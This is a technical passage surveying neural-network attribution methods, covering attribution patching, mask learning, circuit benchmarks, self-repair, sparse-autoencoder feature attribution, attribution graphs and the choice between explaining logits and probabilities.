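The correction works best when the patch changes the activation only slightly. For larger changes, Zhang and Wang split the patch into several steps and correct each one. On IOI, five steps reduced the error for the five most important components from 18% to 3% in GPT-2 and from 20% to 4% in Llama 3.1 (8B). On factual recall in Llama, the error fell only from 53% to 49%. In Pythia-410M, correcting in a single step raised the error on IOI from 22% to 47%, while five steps lowered it to 18%. In the two-feature network, a single step doesn't help because the second derivative at $z = -1$ is also 0.

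The errors in attribution patching can be large enough to matter for finding circuits. One GPT-2 head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it up to 12th. However, the correction takes two backward passes per head and prompt by Zhang and Wang's count, while exact patching takes one forward pass, so it is unclear whether the correction is better than exactly patching the suspicious heads.

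In a follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that a few components account for most of attribution patching's total error, that many errors on a prompt have the same sign, and that a component's error tends to recur on other prompts. They patched a small sample of components exactly and added the sample's median error to the estimates for the other components. In Gemma 2 (9B), this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computation for exact patches of the top-ranked components. For effects averaged over many factual prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error by 75% to 79% compared with plain attribution patching.

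Attribution patching can get the ranking backwards. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained five small transformers to track nested brackets and used attribution patching to predict how much replacing each component with its average would change the loss (the error measure that training minimizes). The correlations with the measured effects were −0.63, −0.22, −0.19, 0.11 and 0.59. In the language model Pythia-70M, the correlation was 0.05, compared with 0.98 for Integrated Gradients. McCann notes that the latter match holds by construction.

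McCann's explanation is that training ends near a minimum of the loss, where the slopes are small and noisy and don't predict the effects of large changes well. This applies less to a logit difference, which training doesn't minimize. The Pythia test was small, with six blocks and eight short texts. But the problem extends beyond the loss of small models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation (0.089) between attribution patching and exact patching in one robot-control model.

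### Learning which components to keep

Mask learning searches for a whole set of important components at once. Each component gets a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1, and its activation becomes a mixture of its values on the two prompts:

$$m\,a + (1 - m)\,a'$$

Gradient descent adjusts the mask values to preserve the model's behavior, with a penalty for keeping too much. The components with high values then form the circuit. Because the masks change many components together, training can account for interactions that patching one component at a time misses, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity of redundant features. In the two-feature network, keeping $x_1$ alone, $x_2$ alone or half of each preserves the output, and the penalty is the same for all three if it is the sum of the mask values.

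Standard mask learning needs a new training run for each circuit size. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, instead learn one score $s_i$ per component that works for all sizes. Each training step draws a random number $k$ of components to keep and sets the masks to

$$m_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i + c_k)}}$$

where the constant $c_k$ makes the masks add up to $k$. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, the masks are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for $k = 1$, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for $k = 2$. A component's mask never falls as $k$ rises, so the circuits nest inside one another like Russian dolls.

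Mask learning is connected to Integrated Gradients through its first training step. All scores start at 0, so every component starts the same fraction of the way between its values on the two prompts, and random values of $k$ sample points along the straight line between those values. Arora and colleagues prove that the expected scores after one step of plain gradient descent are equivalent to Integrated Gradients scores minus their average. Further training can move the scores away from this result.

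### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare such methods on the same models, tasks and contrasting prompts. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. A method ranks either the components or the edges, which are the connections from one component to a later one. The benchmark then keeps the top-ranked part as a circuit $C$ and patches everything else with activations from the contrasting prompt. If $d$ is the logit difference between the right answer and the contrasting one, the circuit's faithfulness is

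$$F(C) = \frac{d(C) - d(\varnothing)}{d(\text{full model}) - d(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ means that everything has been patched. For example, if $d$ is 3 for the full model, −3 with everything patched and 1.5 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 4.5/6, or 0.75.

The benchmark measures this at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and summarizes the curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve and rewards finding components that help the model give the right answer. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1 and rewards matching the full model, including components that work against the right answer. The table shows some CMD values; lower is better.

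| Method for ranking edges | GPT-2 Small, IOI | Qwen2.5 (0.5B), IOI | Qwen2.5 (0.5B), multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated Gradients along the input path | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learned masks (Uniform Gradient Sampling) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Estimates can outperform the exact effects they approximate, for two possible reasons. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it was so slow. Exact patching also measures edges one at a time, while the benchmark patches many together, so the exact effects of single edges can give a poor ranking for building circuits.

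Matryoshka Attribution ranked first on the benchmark's public leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Arora and colleagues themselves see two flaws in this metric. The logit difference has no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can mask low faithfulness at others. CPR also measures area on a linear scale, which gives large circuits most of the weight. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because faithfulness rises from about 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to the whole model.

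CPR is approximately the average faithfulness over all circuit sizes, so a score of 5.6 means the circuits greatly exaggerate the model's preference for the right answer. Arora and colleagues also trained their scores to maximize the same logit difference that the benchmark measures. The result shows that their method is very good at finding components that promote an answer, which is different from finding components that reproduce the model's normal behavior.

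They therefore added a metric called compactness, which counts how often the right answer still scores higher than the contrasting one and gives small circuits more weight. Matryoshka Attribution came first or close behind Integrated Gradients on this metric, depending on the type of component. Its lead is thus much smaller when exaggerating the logit difference doesn't raise the score.

### Components that compensate for each other

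When researchers ablate a component, other components often compensate for part of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that removing one attention layer from a language model increased another layer's effect. The ablation then underestimates what the removed layer contributed in the intact model.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair by comparing an attention head's direct effect with the drop in the correct token's logit when the head is removed. The direct effect is the amount the head's output adds to that logit without going through later components. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for 0.3. They found such compensation for many heads in later layers, across several families of models and on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete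 and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

Some of this compensation is a side effect of normalization. Removing a head often shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalization layer divides by a smaller number, which increases the contribution of everything that remains. If the divisor falls by 2%, a logit of 15 rises by about 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization could account for around 30% of the compensation. Another part comes from neurons that normally erase some of the head's output and have less to erase once the head is removed.

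The best-known example is the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, where three heads copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) that removing all three changes the logit difference by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

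A backup can be impossible to find by examining the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely inactive backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect. Their method measures each candidate's ablation effect before and after removing the main heads and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. In the two-feature network at (1, 1), removing $x_2$ has no effect while $x_1$ is present but lowers the output by 1 once $x_1$ is gone. In GPT-2, the method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. The method only works if the researcher already knows which main heads to remove.

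Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that compensating components switch on after the damage. They tested four language models on true-or-false statements and found that one or two neurons accounted for more than half of each model's preference for the right answer. They then moved these neurons gradually toward their values on the opposite statement and measured how much other components contributed. If $\lambda$ is the position on the scale from +1 to −1, the contribution of component $r$ was close to a straight line:

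$$E_r(\lambda) = b_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of the 81 components examined, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative, whereas a backup that switches on would produce a flat line followed by a rise. Many of these components already counted against the right answer in the intact model, and this effect shrank as the main neurons' signal weakened. This suggests that ablation reduces an existing opposing effect rather than switching on a backup.

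The two accounts imply different attribution scores in the intact model, where a counterweight can have a negative score but a completely inactive backup has a score of zero. The straight-line result covers only the range between the two prompts' values. It also may not hold for all compensation, because Ahmad and colleagues selected components that directly promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, though they found the same pattern in seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's IOI circuit.

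### Are circuits consistent and specific?

A circuit is most useful as an explanation of a task if it stays similar across prompts and differs from the circuits for other tasks. Li and Subramani tested both properties on six tasks and five models. They took the top 10% of components for each of 1,000 prompts per task, and defined the task's circuit as the components that were in the top 10% for at least half of the prompts. To test specificity, they compared the drop in accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit with the average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits. The table shows the results for components ranked with Integrated Gradients.

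| Units in the circuit | Median share of each prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra loss of accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits of heads and blocks were therefore consistent but hardly specific. For example, ablating the circuit for addition typically damaged another task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit did. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred across prompts. Relevance Patching showed the same contrast, with a somewhat larger specificity gap of 5.4 points for heads and blocks. In an initial test, features from sparse autoencoders gave similar results to neurons.

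Much of the overlap between circuits for different tasks consists of MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 (3B), 14 of the 17 components that all six circuits shared were MLP blocks. These blocks may perform general computations that every task needs, or they may contain different neurons for different tasks. Scores for whole blocks can't distinguish between these possibilities. Either way, a large drop in accuracy after ablating a circuit is weak evidence that the circuit is specific to the task.

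The scoring method also affects which components are included in a circuit. On the same task, the head-and-block circuits from Integrated Gradients and Relevance Patching had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 would mean identical circuits. Integrated Gradients circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

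## Importance of sparse autoencoder features

Single neurons are awkward to use as units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. According to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), this is likely because a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites activations using many more units than there are neurons. Only a few of these units, called latent features, are active at a time. Attribution methods can score them in the same way as neurons.

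### From activations to latent features

An SAE works on the activation vector $x$ at one layer and one token. Its encoder computes a number for every latent feature, and a selection rule turns these numbers into activations $z_j$, most of which are zero. A ReLU rule keeps every positive number, while a TopK rule keeps only the $k$ largest. Each feature also has a fixed direction $d_j$, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features to approximate $x$:

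$$x = b + \sum_j z_j d_j + \varepsilon$$

Here $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the features miss. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, uses public SAEs for the language model Pythia-70M that select 16 of 32,768 features at each token. At layers 3 and 4, these SAEs leave 12.5% and 14.8% of the variance unexplained.

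### Activity and effect

A feature's activity is when and how strongly it fires. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts on which it fires most. Its effect is what it does to the output $f$, and by the chain rule the slope is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = d_j \cdot \nabla_x f$$

The slope in this formula depends only on the feature's direction and on how the later layers process it. The encoder determines when the feature fires but doesn't appear in the formula.

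Ablating a feature means replacing $x$ with $x - z_j d_j$, and steering means adding a chosen multiple $c\,d_j$ to $x$. Attribution patching can estimate the effect of either change from the gradient. Ablating a feature that is inactive on a prompt has no effect, but steering with it can still change the output.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the model's weights to compare a feature with both the tokens it recognizes and the tokens whose logits it raises. A feature can also fire in one part of an input because of something in another part. In an example from *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), a feature labeled "Despair" fired most strongly on a patch of floor, but attribution traced its activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the image.

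Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show why a feature's activity can't establish its effect on the output. Like the copied input in the discussion of Shapley values, a feature can predict the output perfectly across natural prompts even though changing that feature alone doesn't change the output.

The problem also arises in practice. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the language model Gemma 2 (9B) assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that a statistical test of association ranked first barely changed this, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example for its contrast, but they also tested four models on up to eleven tasks. For ablations that had any effect, the gradient estimate had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. A linear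 probe, a simple model fitted to predict the output from the feature's activation, had the right sign in only 17% to 35%. The probe scored below chance partly because it used only the last token, where many of the features never fired, and a prediction of zero counted as wrong.

The gradient was also better than the statistical test or the probe for choosing features to steer with. Across 28 combinations of model and task, it ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first 16 times, compared with 3 for the test and 1 for the probe. Its estimates of the effect were almost exact for small steps and usually had the right sign when the step matched the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that strength, most estimates were off by more than half.

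A feature can have a large effect on a model's output without having a consistent effect across contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts and compared how the logits changed. They found features that were interpretable and affected the output but gave no stable direction for steering.

### Scores from a probe, tested on the model

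In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared several attribution methods on the features of one SAE. The SAE had 32,768 features and was applied to layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. The inputs came from SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. They trained two probes to predict the label from the feature activations at the last token: a linear probe (76% accurate) and a small neural network (74% accurate). They then used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to score the features by their contributions to a probe's output.

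The three methods give identical scores for the linear probe by construction. For the nonlinear probe, their rank correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 across 116 features that fired often enough to test.

To test the scores, Xie and Al-Moubayed raised each of the 116 features in GPT-2 itself and measured the change in the logit for "wonderful" minus the logit for "awful". They ran the comparison case through the SAE too, so that reconstruction error wouldn't count as an effect. The table shows how well the scores, averaged over 2,000 sentences, correlated with these changes. Asterisks mark correlations that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

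| Probe | Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Nonlinear | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Nonlinear | Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Nonlinear | Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Nonlinear | Size of probe weights | −0.01 | not applicable |

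The methods therefore matched one another much better than they matched the model. In ten random samples of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after correction. But the linear probe's average correlation with size was still 0.26, so the samples were probably too small.

The averaged scores failed on direction because their signs are mostly due to chance. For the linear probe, a feature's averaged score is its weight times the difference between its mean activation in the 2,000 test sentences and in 100 reference sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so the size and sign of that difference are mostly random. Averaged SHAP scores for the nonlinear probe cancel in the same way. The probe weight keeps its sign, which may be why it did better.

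Scores for single sentences avoid this cancellation, since an active feature's value is usually above its average. In a test on 100 sentences, their correlation with the direction of ablation effects was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the nonlinear one, counting only active features. The averaged scores had correlations of −0.31 and −0.44. Among active features, single-sentence scores predicted the size of effects no better than averaged scores for the linear probe, and worse for the nonlinear one. They seemed much better across all features only because they reflected which features were active.

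Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed, either by deleting a sentence's only sentiment word or by adding a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. They used 100 pairs for each type of edit. They then checked whether the scores ranked the features whose activations had changed above randomly chosen ones, using AUROC, the probability that a changed feature outranks an unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance. SHAP reached 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions, although GPT-2's logit difference moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions.

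Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The design may also explain part of the gap, because insertions always came at the end of the sentence, next to the token whose activations the probe used, while deletions could be anywhere. The features that responded to a deleted word may also be inactive in the edited sentence, which leaves little for a score on that sentence to detect.

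The study covers one small model, one SAE and one task. Its main limitation is that the scores explain the probe, while the test measures GPT-2. SHAP could describe the probe perfectly and still fail the test if GPT-2 uses other features to choose between "wonderful" and "awful". Results from Guo and colleagues suggest this mismatch matters a great deal. On GPT-2, gradients of the model's own output had the right sign for 92% of ablations, compared with 21% for their probe, though on different tasks.

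### Attribution graphs

Tracing a computation through several layers requires scores for the effect of one latent feature on another. The nonlinear MLP blocks between layers make this difficult. A transcoder avoids this difficulty by predicting an MLP block's output from its input as a sum of a few feature directions. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which each feature is computed from the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

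A replacement model uses the transcoder's prediction in place of every MLP block. The best one for an 18-layer language model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded easy prompts where the original was more than 80% confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion weights on prompts from its own tasks, so agreement depends heavily on the model and the prompts.

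To explain a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. It adds each layer's reconstruction error back in and freezes the attention weights and normalization divisors at their original values. Its output then matches the original exactly on that prompt. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to the input of a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

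where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the slope of the target's input with respect to it. This is gradient times input between two features. With everything else frozen, the contributions add up to the target's input, apart from constant terms, so completeness holds for every feature in the graph.

The attribution graph consists of these contributions, drawn as edges between tokens, features, errors and output logits. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG", the graph contained paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for each word's first letter. The word "National" had almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph does not show because the attention weights are frozen.

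### Checking graphs against the original model

The added errors guarantee that the two models match exactly on the original prompt, so the match is no evidence that they work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features in the original model and compared the results with the graph. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size. Reversing the sign of the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path, left the other mostly intact, and changed the answer from 95 to 98. Across prompts, they found the effects mostly consistent with the graphs. They kept attention weights fixed in these experiments too, so the tests couldn't detect effects caused by changes in attention.

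In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) ran a larger numerical check on FLUX.1 [schnell], a diffusion model that generates images by removing noise in steps. They built 86 graphs and took the 30 most influential features from each. They ablated these features one at a time in the original model and measured the change in the inputs to the other 29. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.68 for graphs that explained an image feature and 0.55 for graphs that explained a text feature. Mazur and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.72 from a similar test by Ameisen and colleagues on a language model.

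These correlations are far from chance, but they cover only the size of effects, not their sign, and only the most influential features. Features with similar predicted effects could have measured effects that differed tenfold. The graphs also came from the study's own case studies, so they aren't a random sample.

Mazur and colleagues also tested whether attribution graphs help control the output. FLUX often draws a red stop sign when asked for a white one. Across eight such prompts, suppressing the main feature for red produced the requested color in 56% of images, compared with 36% without intervention. Adding three features from the attribution graph to the intervention raised this to 82%, while adding three features that tended to fire together with the main one raised it to 77%. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but using the graph's features ruined the object in 14%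 of images, compared with 22% for the other three.

TopK SAEs cause a special problem for graphs. Suppose $k$ is 2 and three features have encoder scores of 5, 3 and 2.9, so that only the first two are active. If ablating an earlier feature raises the third score to 3.1, the third feature's activation jumps from 0 to 3.1 and the second's drops from 3 to 0. A graph that includes only the originally active features predicts no change.

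Li found that ablating one feature changed which features the TopK rule selected at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of SAEs. For Pythia-70M, the standard graph's median error was 0.739 times the size of the true change in activations. Reapplying the TopK rule to the predicted scores reduced the median error to 0.121 times that size.

### What reconstruction error leaves unattributed

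Attribution graphs represent reconstruction error as error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph doesn't explain what produced them. In the graphs from Mazur and colleagues, features accounted for 84% of the input to text features, and error nodes for 3.5%. For image features, the shares were 46% and 30%, although the error nodes also included features left out to save computation. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for cross-layer transcoders, reports that its transcoders explain about 70% to 80% of the variance in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 (1B).

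The reconstruction error can also change when a feature changes. Li wrote the predicted activations back into Pythia-70M, kept the original reconstruction error, and measured the model's preference for the verb form that matched the subject. These activations were more accurate than the standard graph's but gave worse predictions of the output, which were off by an average of 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph. Assuming no effect would have been off by 0.237.

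When one feature replaces another in the SAE's selection, the decoder's output changes more than the model's real activation does. In the original model, a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess, but holding the error fixed leaves the excess in. The problem grows over several layers. Li predicted the effect of an ablation two layers later using only the features at the middle layer, and the median error was 0.884 with the standard graph. Using the full activation change at the middle layer, including the part the SAE misses, reduced the median error to 0.053.

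## Explaining the computation versus explaining the decision

A score can describe correctly how a network computed a logit and still not explain why the network chose that class. Consider a network with three inputs and two classes, A and B, whose logits are

$$z_A = 2x_1 + 5x_3, \qquad z_B = x_2 + 5x_3$$

At the input (1, 1, 1), the logits for A and B are 7 and 6, so softmax gives A a probability of 0.73. With a baseline of zero, the three inputs contribute 2, 0 and 5 to $z_A$. These scores are exact because the function is linear, and $x_3$ has the highest. But $x_3$ raises both logits equally, so it has no effect on the choice between A and B. The contributions to $z_A - z_B$ are 2, −1 and 0, which means $x_1$ shifts the choice toward A and $x_2$ shifts it toward B. Deleting $x_3$ leaves the probability of A at 0.73, while deleting $x_1$ lowers it to 0.27 and changes the decision to B.

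Real networks also have such shared evidence. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) describes a photograph of a zebra and an elephant for which LRP produced the same map for both classes, highlighting both animals. A contrastive version of LRP highlighted only the zebra for "zebra" and only the elephant for "elephant".

### Shifting every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, turned this problem into a general argument. Take any function $g$ of the input and add it to every logit. Softmax cancels it:

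$$\frac{e^{z_c + g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{z_c}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_k e^{z_k}} = p_c$$

The probabilities stay the same for every input, but the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of $g$, which can be anything. In the example, adding $-5x_3$ to both logits reduces the score of $x_3$ to 0. Adding $100x_2$ instead gives $x_2$ the highest score for A, although $x_2$ counts against A.

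Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that single logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own. This is slightly overstated, since the altered network does compute different logits and the gradients describe them correctly. But the gradients can't support a claim about the classification, because it is the same in both networks.

The gradient of the log-probability doesn't have this problem:

$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla z_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k$$

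The sum is an average of all the classes' logit gradients, weighted by class probability. Adding $g$ changes both terms by the same amount, so the change cancels.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, tried such a shift on VGG19, an image classifier. They added up the activations in the top left cell of the last grid of feature maps, multiplied the total by 10, and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM maps computed from logits then highlighted the top left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Maps computed from probabilities didn't change. The added connection has no effect on the loss, so it gets no error signal and further training wouldn't remove it.

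Using probabilities doesn't make gradients reliable in general. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a small, rapid wave to the loss can change its gradient greatly. For example, a wave of amplitude 0.001 and frequency 10,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change the gradient by 10. This objection is weaker than the logit shift because it requires changing the network's predictions slightly. With a single input feature, the wave would also barely affect Integrated Gradients, because the feature's score must equal the change in output from the baseline.

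The shift argument applies only to softmax. Some networks give each label a separate yes-or-no probability, which depends on that label's logit alone. Adding $g$ would change those probabilities, so explaining a single logit does explain the decision about that label.

### Why gradient maps look sensible anyway

If logit gradients can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that they often highlight the object in a photograph. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a classifier contains an implicit model of what images of each class look like. One can read its logits as a probability density over images and classes:

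$$p(x, c) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the total 1. Computing the probability of each class for a given image from this density gives back the ordinary softmax formula. If the classes are equally common, the gradient of $z_c$ then shows which pixel changes would make the image more typical of class $c$. The maps would look sensible if this implicit density happened to resemble the real distribution of images.

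To test the idea, Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. One was trained with score matching, which brings the implicit density closer to the data, another with a reversed form of score matching, and a third with a penalty on large gradients. They then generated images by changing random inputs to raise a class's logit, and checked how often a separate classifier recognized the intended class.

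| Training | Accuracy on real images | Generated images recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Reversed score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |

Next, Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured how much of its accuracy each network kept. The networks with score matching or the gradient penalty did best, and the one with reversed score matching did worst. Because some networks might tolerate damaged images better than others, they repeated the test on the standard network alone, using each network's gradients to choose the pixels. The gradients from score matching and the gradient penalty worked better than the standard network's own.

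The last result suggests that a good gradient map may reflect the images more than the network it is supposed to explain. But it doesn't establish the density account. The gradient penalty produced the most recognizable images even though it wasn't designed to model the data, so smoother gradients might explain the results just as well. Srinivas and Fleuret call the density account a possible explanation and don't know why ordinary training would produce such a density.

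The argument also affects tests that delete pixels and measure the change in a logit. Under the density reading, that change measures how much less typical the damaged image is of the class. In the example with three inputs, deleting $x_3$ lowers $z_A$ from 7 to 2, the largest drop for any input, but does not change the probability of A. A test based on logits would therefore give a method a better score for ranking $x_3$ first. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring probabilities or accuracy instead.

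### Choosing the attribution target

Several attribution targets remove the effect of a shared shift. The table gives the Integrated Gradients scores for the example, with a baseline of zero.

| Attribution target | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Logit of A minus logit of B | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Logit of A minus the average logit | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Probability of A | 0.46 | −0.23 | 0 |
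| Log-probability of A | 0.76 | −0.38 | 0 |

With two classes, the targets other than the single logit differ only in scale, but this is no longer true with three. Suppose class C always has a logit of 4. Subtracting B's logit from A's still gives $x_3$ a score of 0, but subtracting C's gives it 5. Subtracting the average of all three logits gives the inputs scores of 1.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Without $x_3$, the network would predict C with a probability of 0.84. So $x_3$ plays no part in why A scores higher than B, but it is the main reason A scores higher than C. The user therefore has to decide which class the explanation should compare A with.

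Explaining a probability makes this decision automatically, since

$$\nabla p_c = p_c \sum_k p_k\,\nabla(z_c - z_k)$$

This compares class $c$ with every alternative and gives the more probable ones more weight. At (1, 1, 1), B has probability 0.26 and C has probability 0.04, so the gradient mostly describes the choice between A and B. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) confirms the value of this weighted contrast but criticizes the supporting experiments for scoring methods by changes in the class's probability, which favors a method that explains the probability.

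The main argument against explaining probabilities instead of logits is saturation: a probability near 0 or 1 barely changes even when the logits do. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which scores the components of language models, explains logits partly for this reason. Explaining probabilities also requires passing relevance back through the softmax, and any error in that step spreads to the whole network.

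Explaining the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, can avoid both saturation and arbitrary shifts. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) studies which training documents influenced a language model, but its formulas apply here too. They show that the gradient of the log-probability is the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by $1 - p$. At a probability of 0.999, the log-probability's gradient is therefore only a thousandth the size of the log-odds' gradient. With two classes, the log-odds are the difference between the logits. Saturation is therefore a reason to avoid explaining probabilities directly, but not a reason to explain a single logit.

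Integrated Gradients can also handle this saturation. *IG-Lens* (2026) includes softmax in the integration path to divide a change in probability among a transformer's layers, and the layers' shares add up exactly to that change. Older layer-by-layer methods add up contributions to logits instead.

Even a constant shift in the output can distort methods whose scores add up to it. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports that the raw logit of the target token in GPT-2 is around −100. Applying LRP to that logit mainly explains the arbitrary offset and can reverse the signs of the scores. The paper instead applies LRP to the logit minus the average over the vocabulary, or to the difference between two tokens' logits when there is a natural alternative.

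Neither logits nor probabilities are consistently the better target to explain in experiments. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) tested image networks with a planted trigger. Methods like Grad-CAM did better explaining probabilities, while methods like Integrated Gradients did better explaining logits. Explaining logits also made gradient and path methods better at locating the trigger. The differences shrank as the number of classes grew, and for path methods a contrastive target did about as well as the better of logits and probabilities.

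*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) found the opposite for its own path method. On a test that inserts and deletes pixels, switching from probabilities to logits lowered the method's score in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, by an average of 0.13. The two results may differ because the tests differ. A planted trigger is designed to favor one class, so there may be little shared evidence for a contrast to remove.

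### Competition between classes

One can also keep the target unchanged and compare maps computed for every class. Gupta and Arora (2019) do this with gradient times input scores in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*. They keep a pixel's positive score for the chosen class only if it is that pixel's highest score for any class, and a negative score only if it is the lowest. They set all other scores to 0. With random weights and 1,000 classes, each pixel would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping its score, so the map would be nearly blank.

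This rule is cruder than subtraction. If $x_3$ contributed 5.01 to A and 5 to B, it would keep its full score of 5.01 for A, although it adds only 0.01 to the difference. If it contributed 4.99 to A instead, its score for A would be zero.

Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025) argue in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that maps highlight both relevant and irrelevant features because they are computed from logits. They use a softer form of competition between classes. In the paper's first version, *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*, they apply softmax to the classes' scores at each pixel and multiply the original score by the resulting weight. They also remove pixels whose weight is barely above chance. In the two-class example, this would remove $x_3$, which supports both classes equally.

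The latest version of the paper reports improvements of up to twofold across 18 attribution methods and 7 network architectures. The first version tested five methods on a grid of four photographs from different classes, measuring the share of each class's attribution that fell on the right photograph. For the image network ResNet-50, the results were:

| Method | Original map | With competition |
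|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Gradient times input | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.92 |

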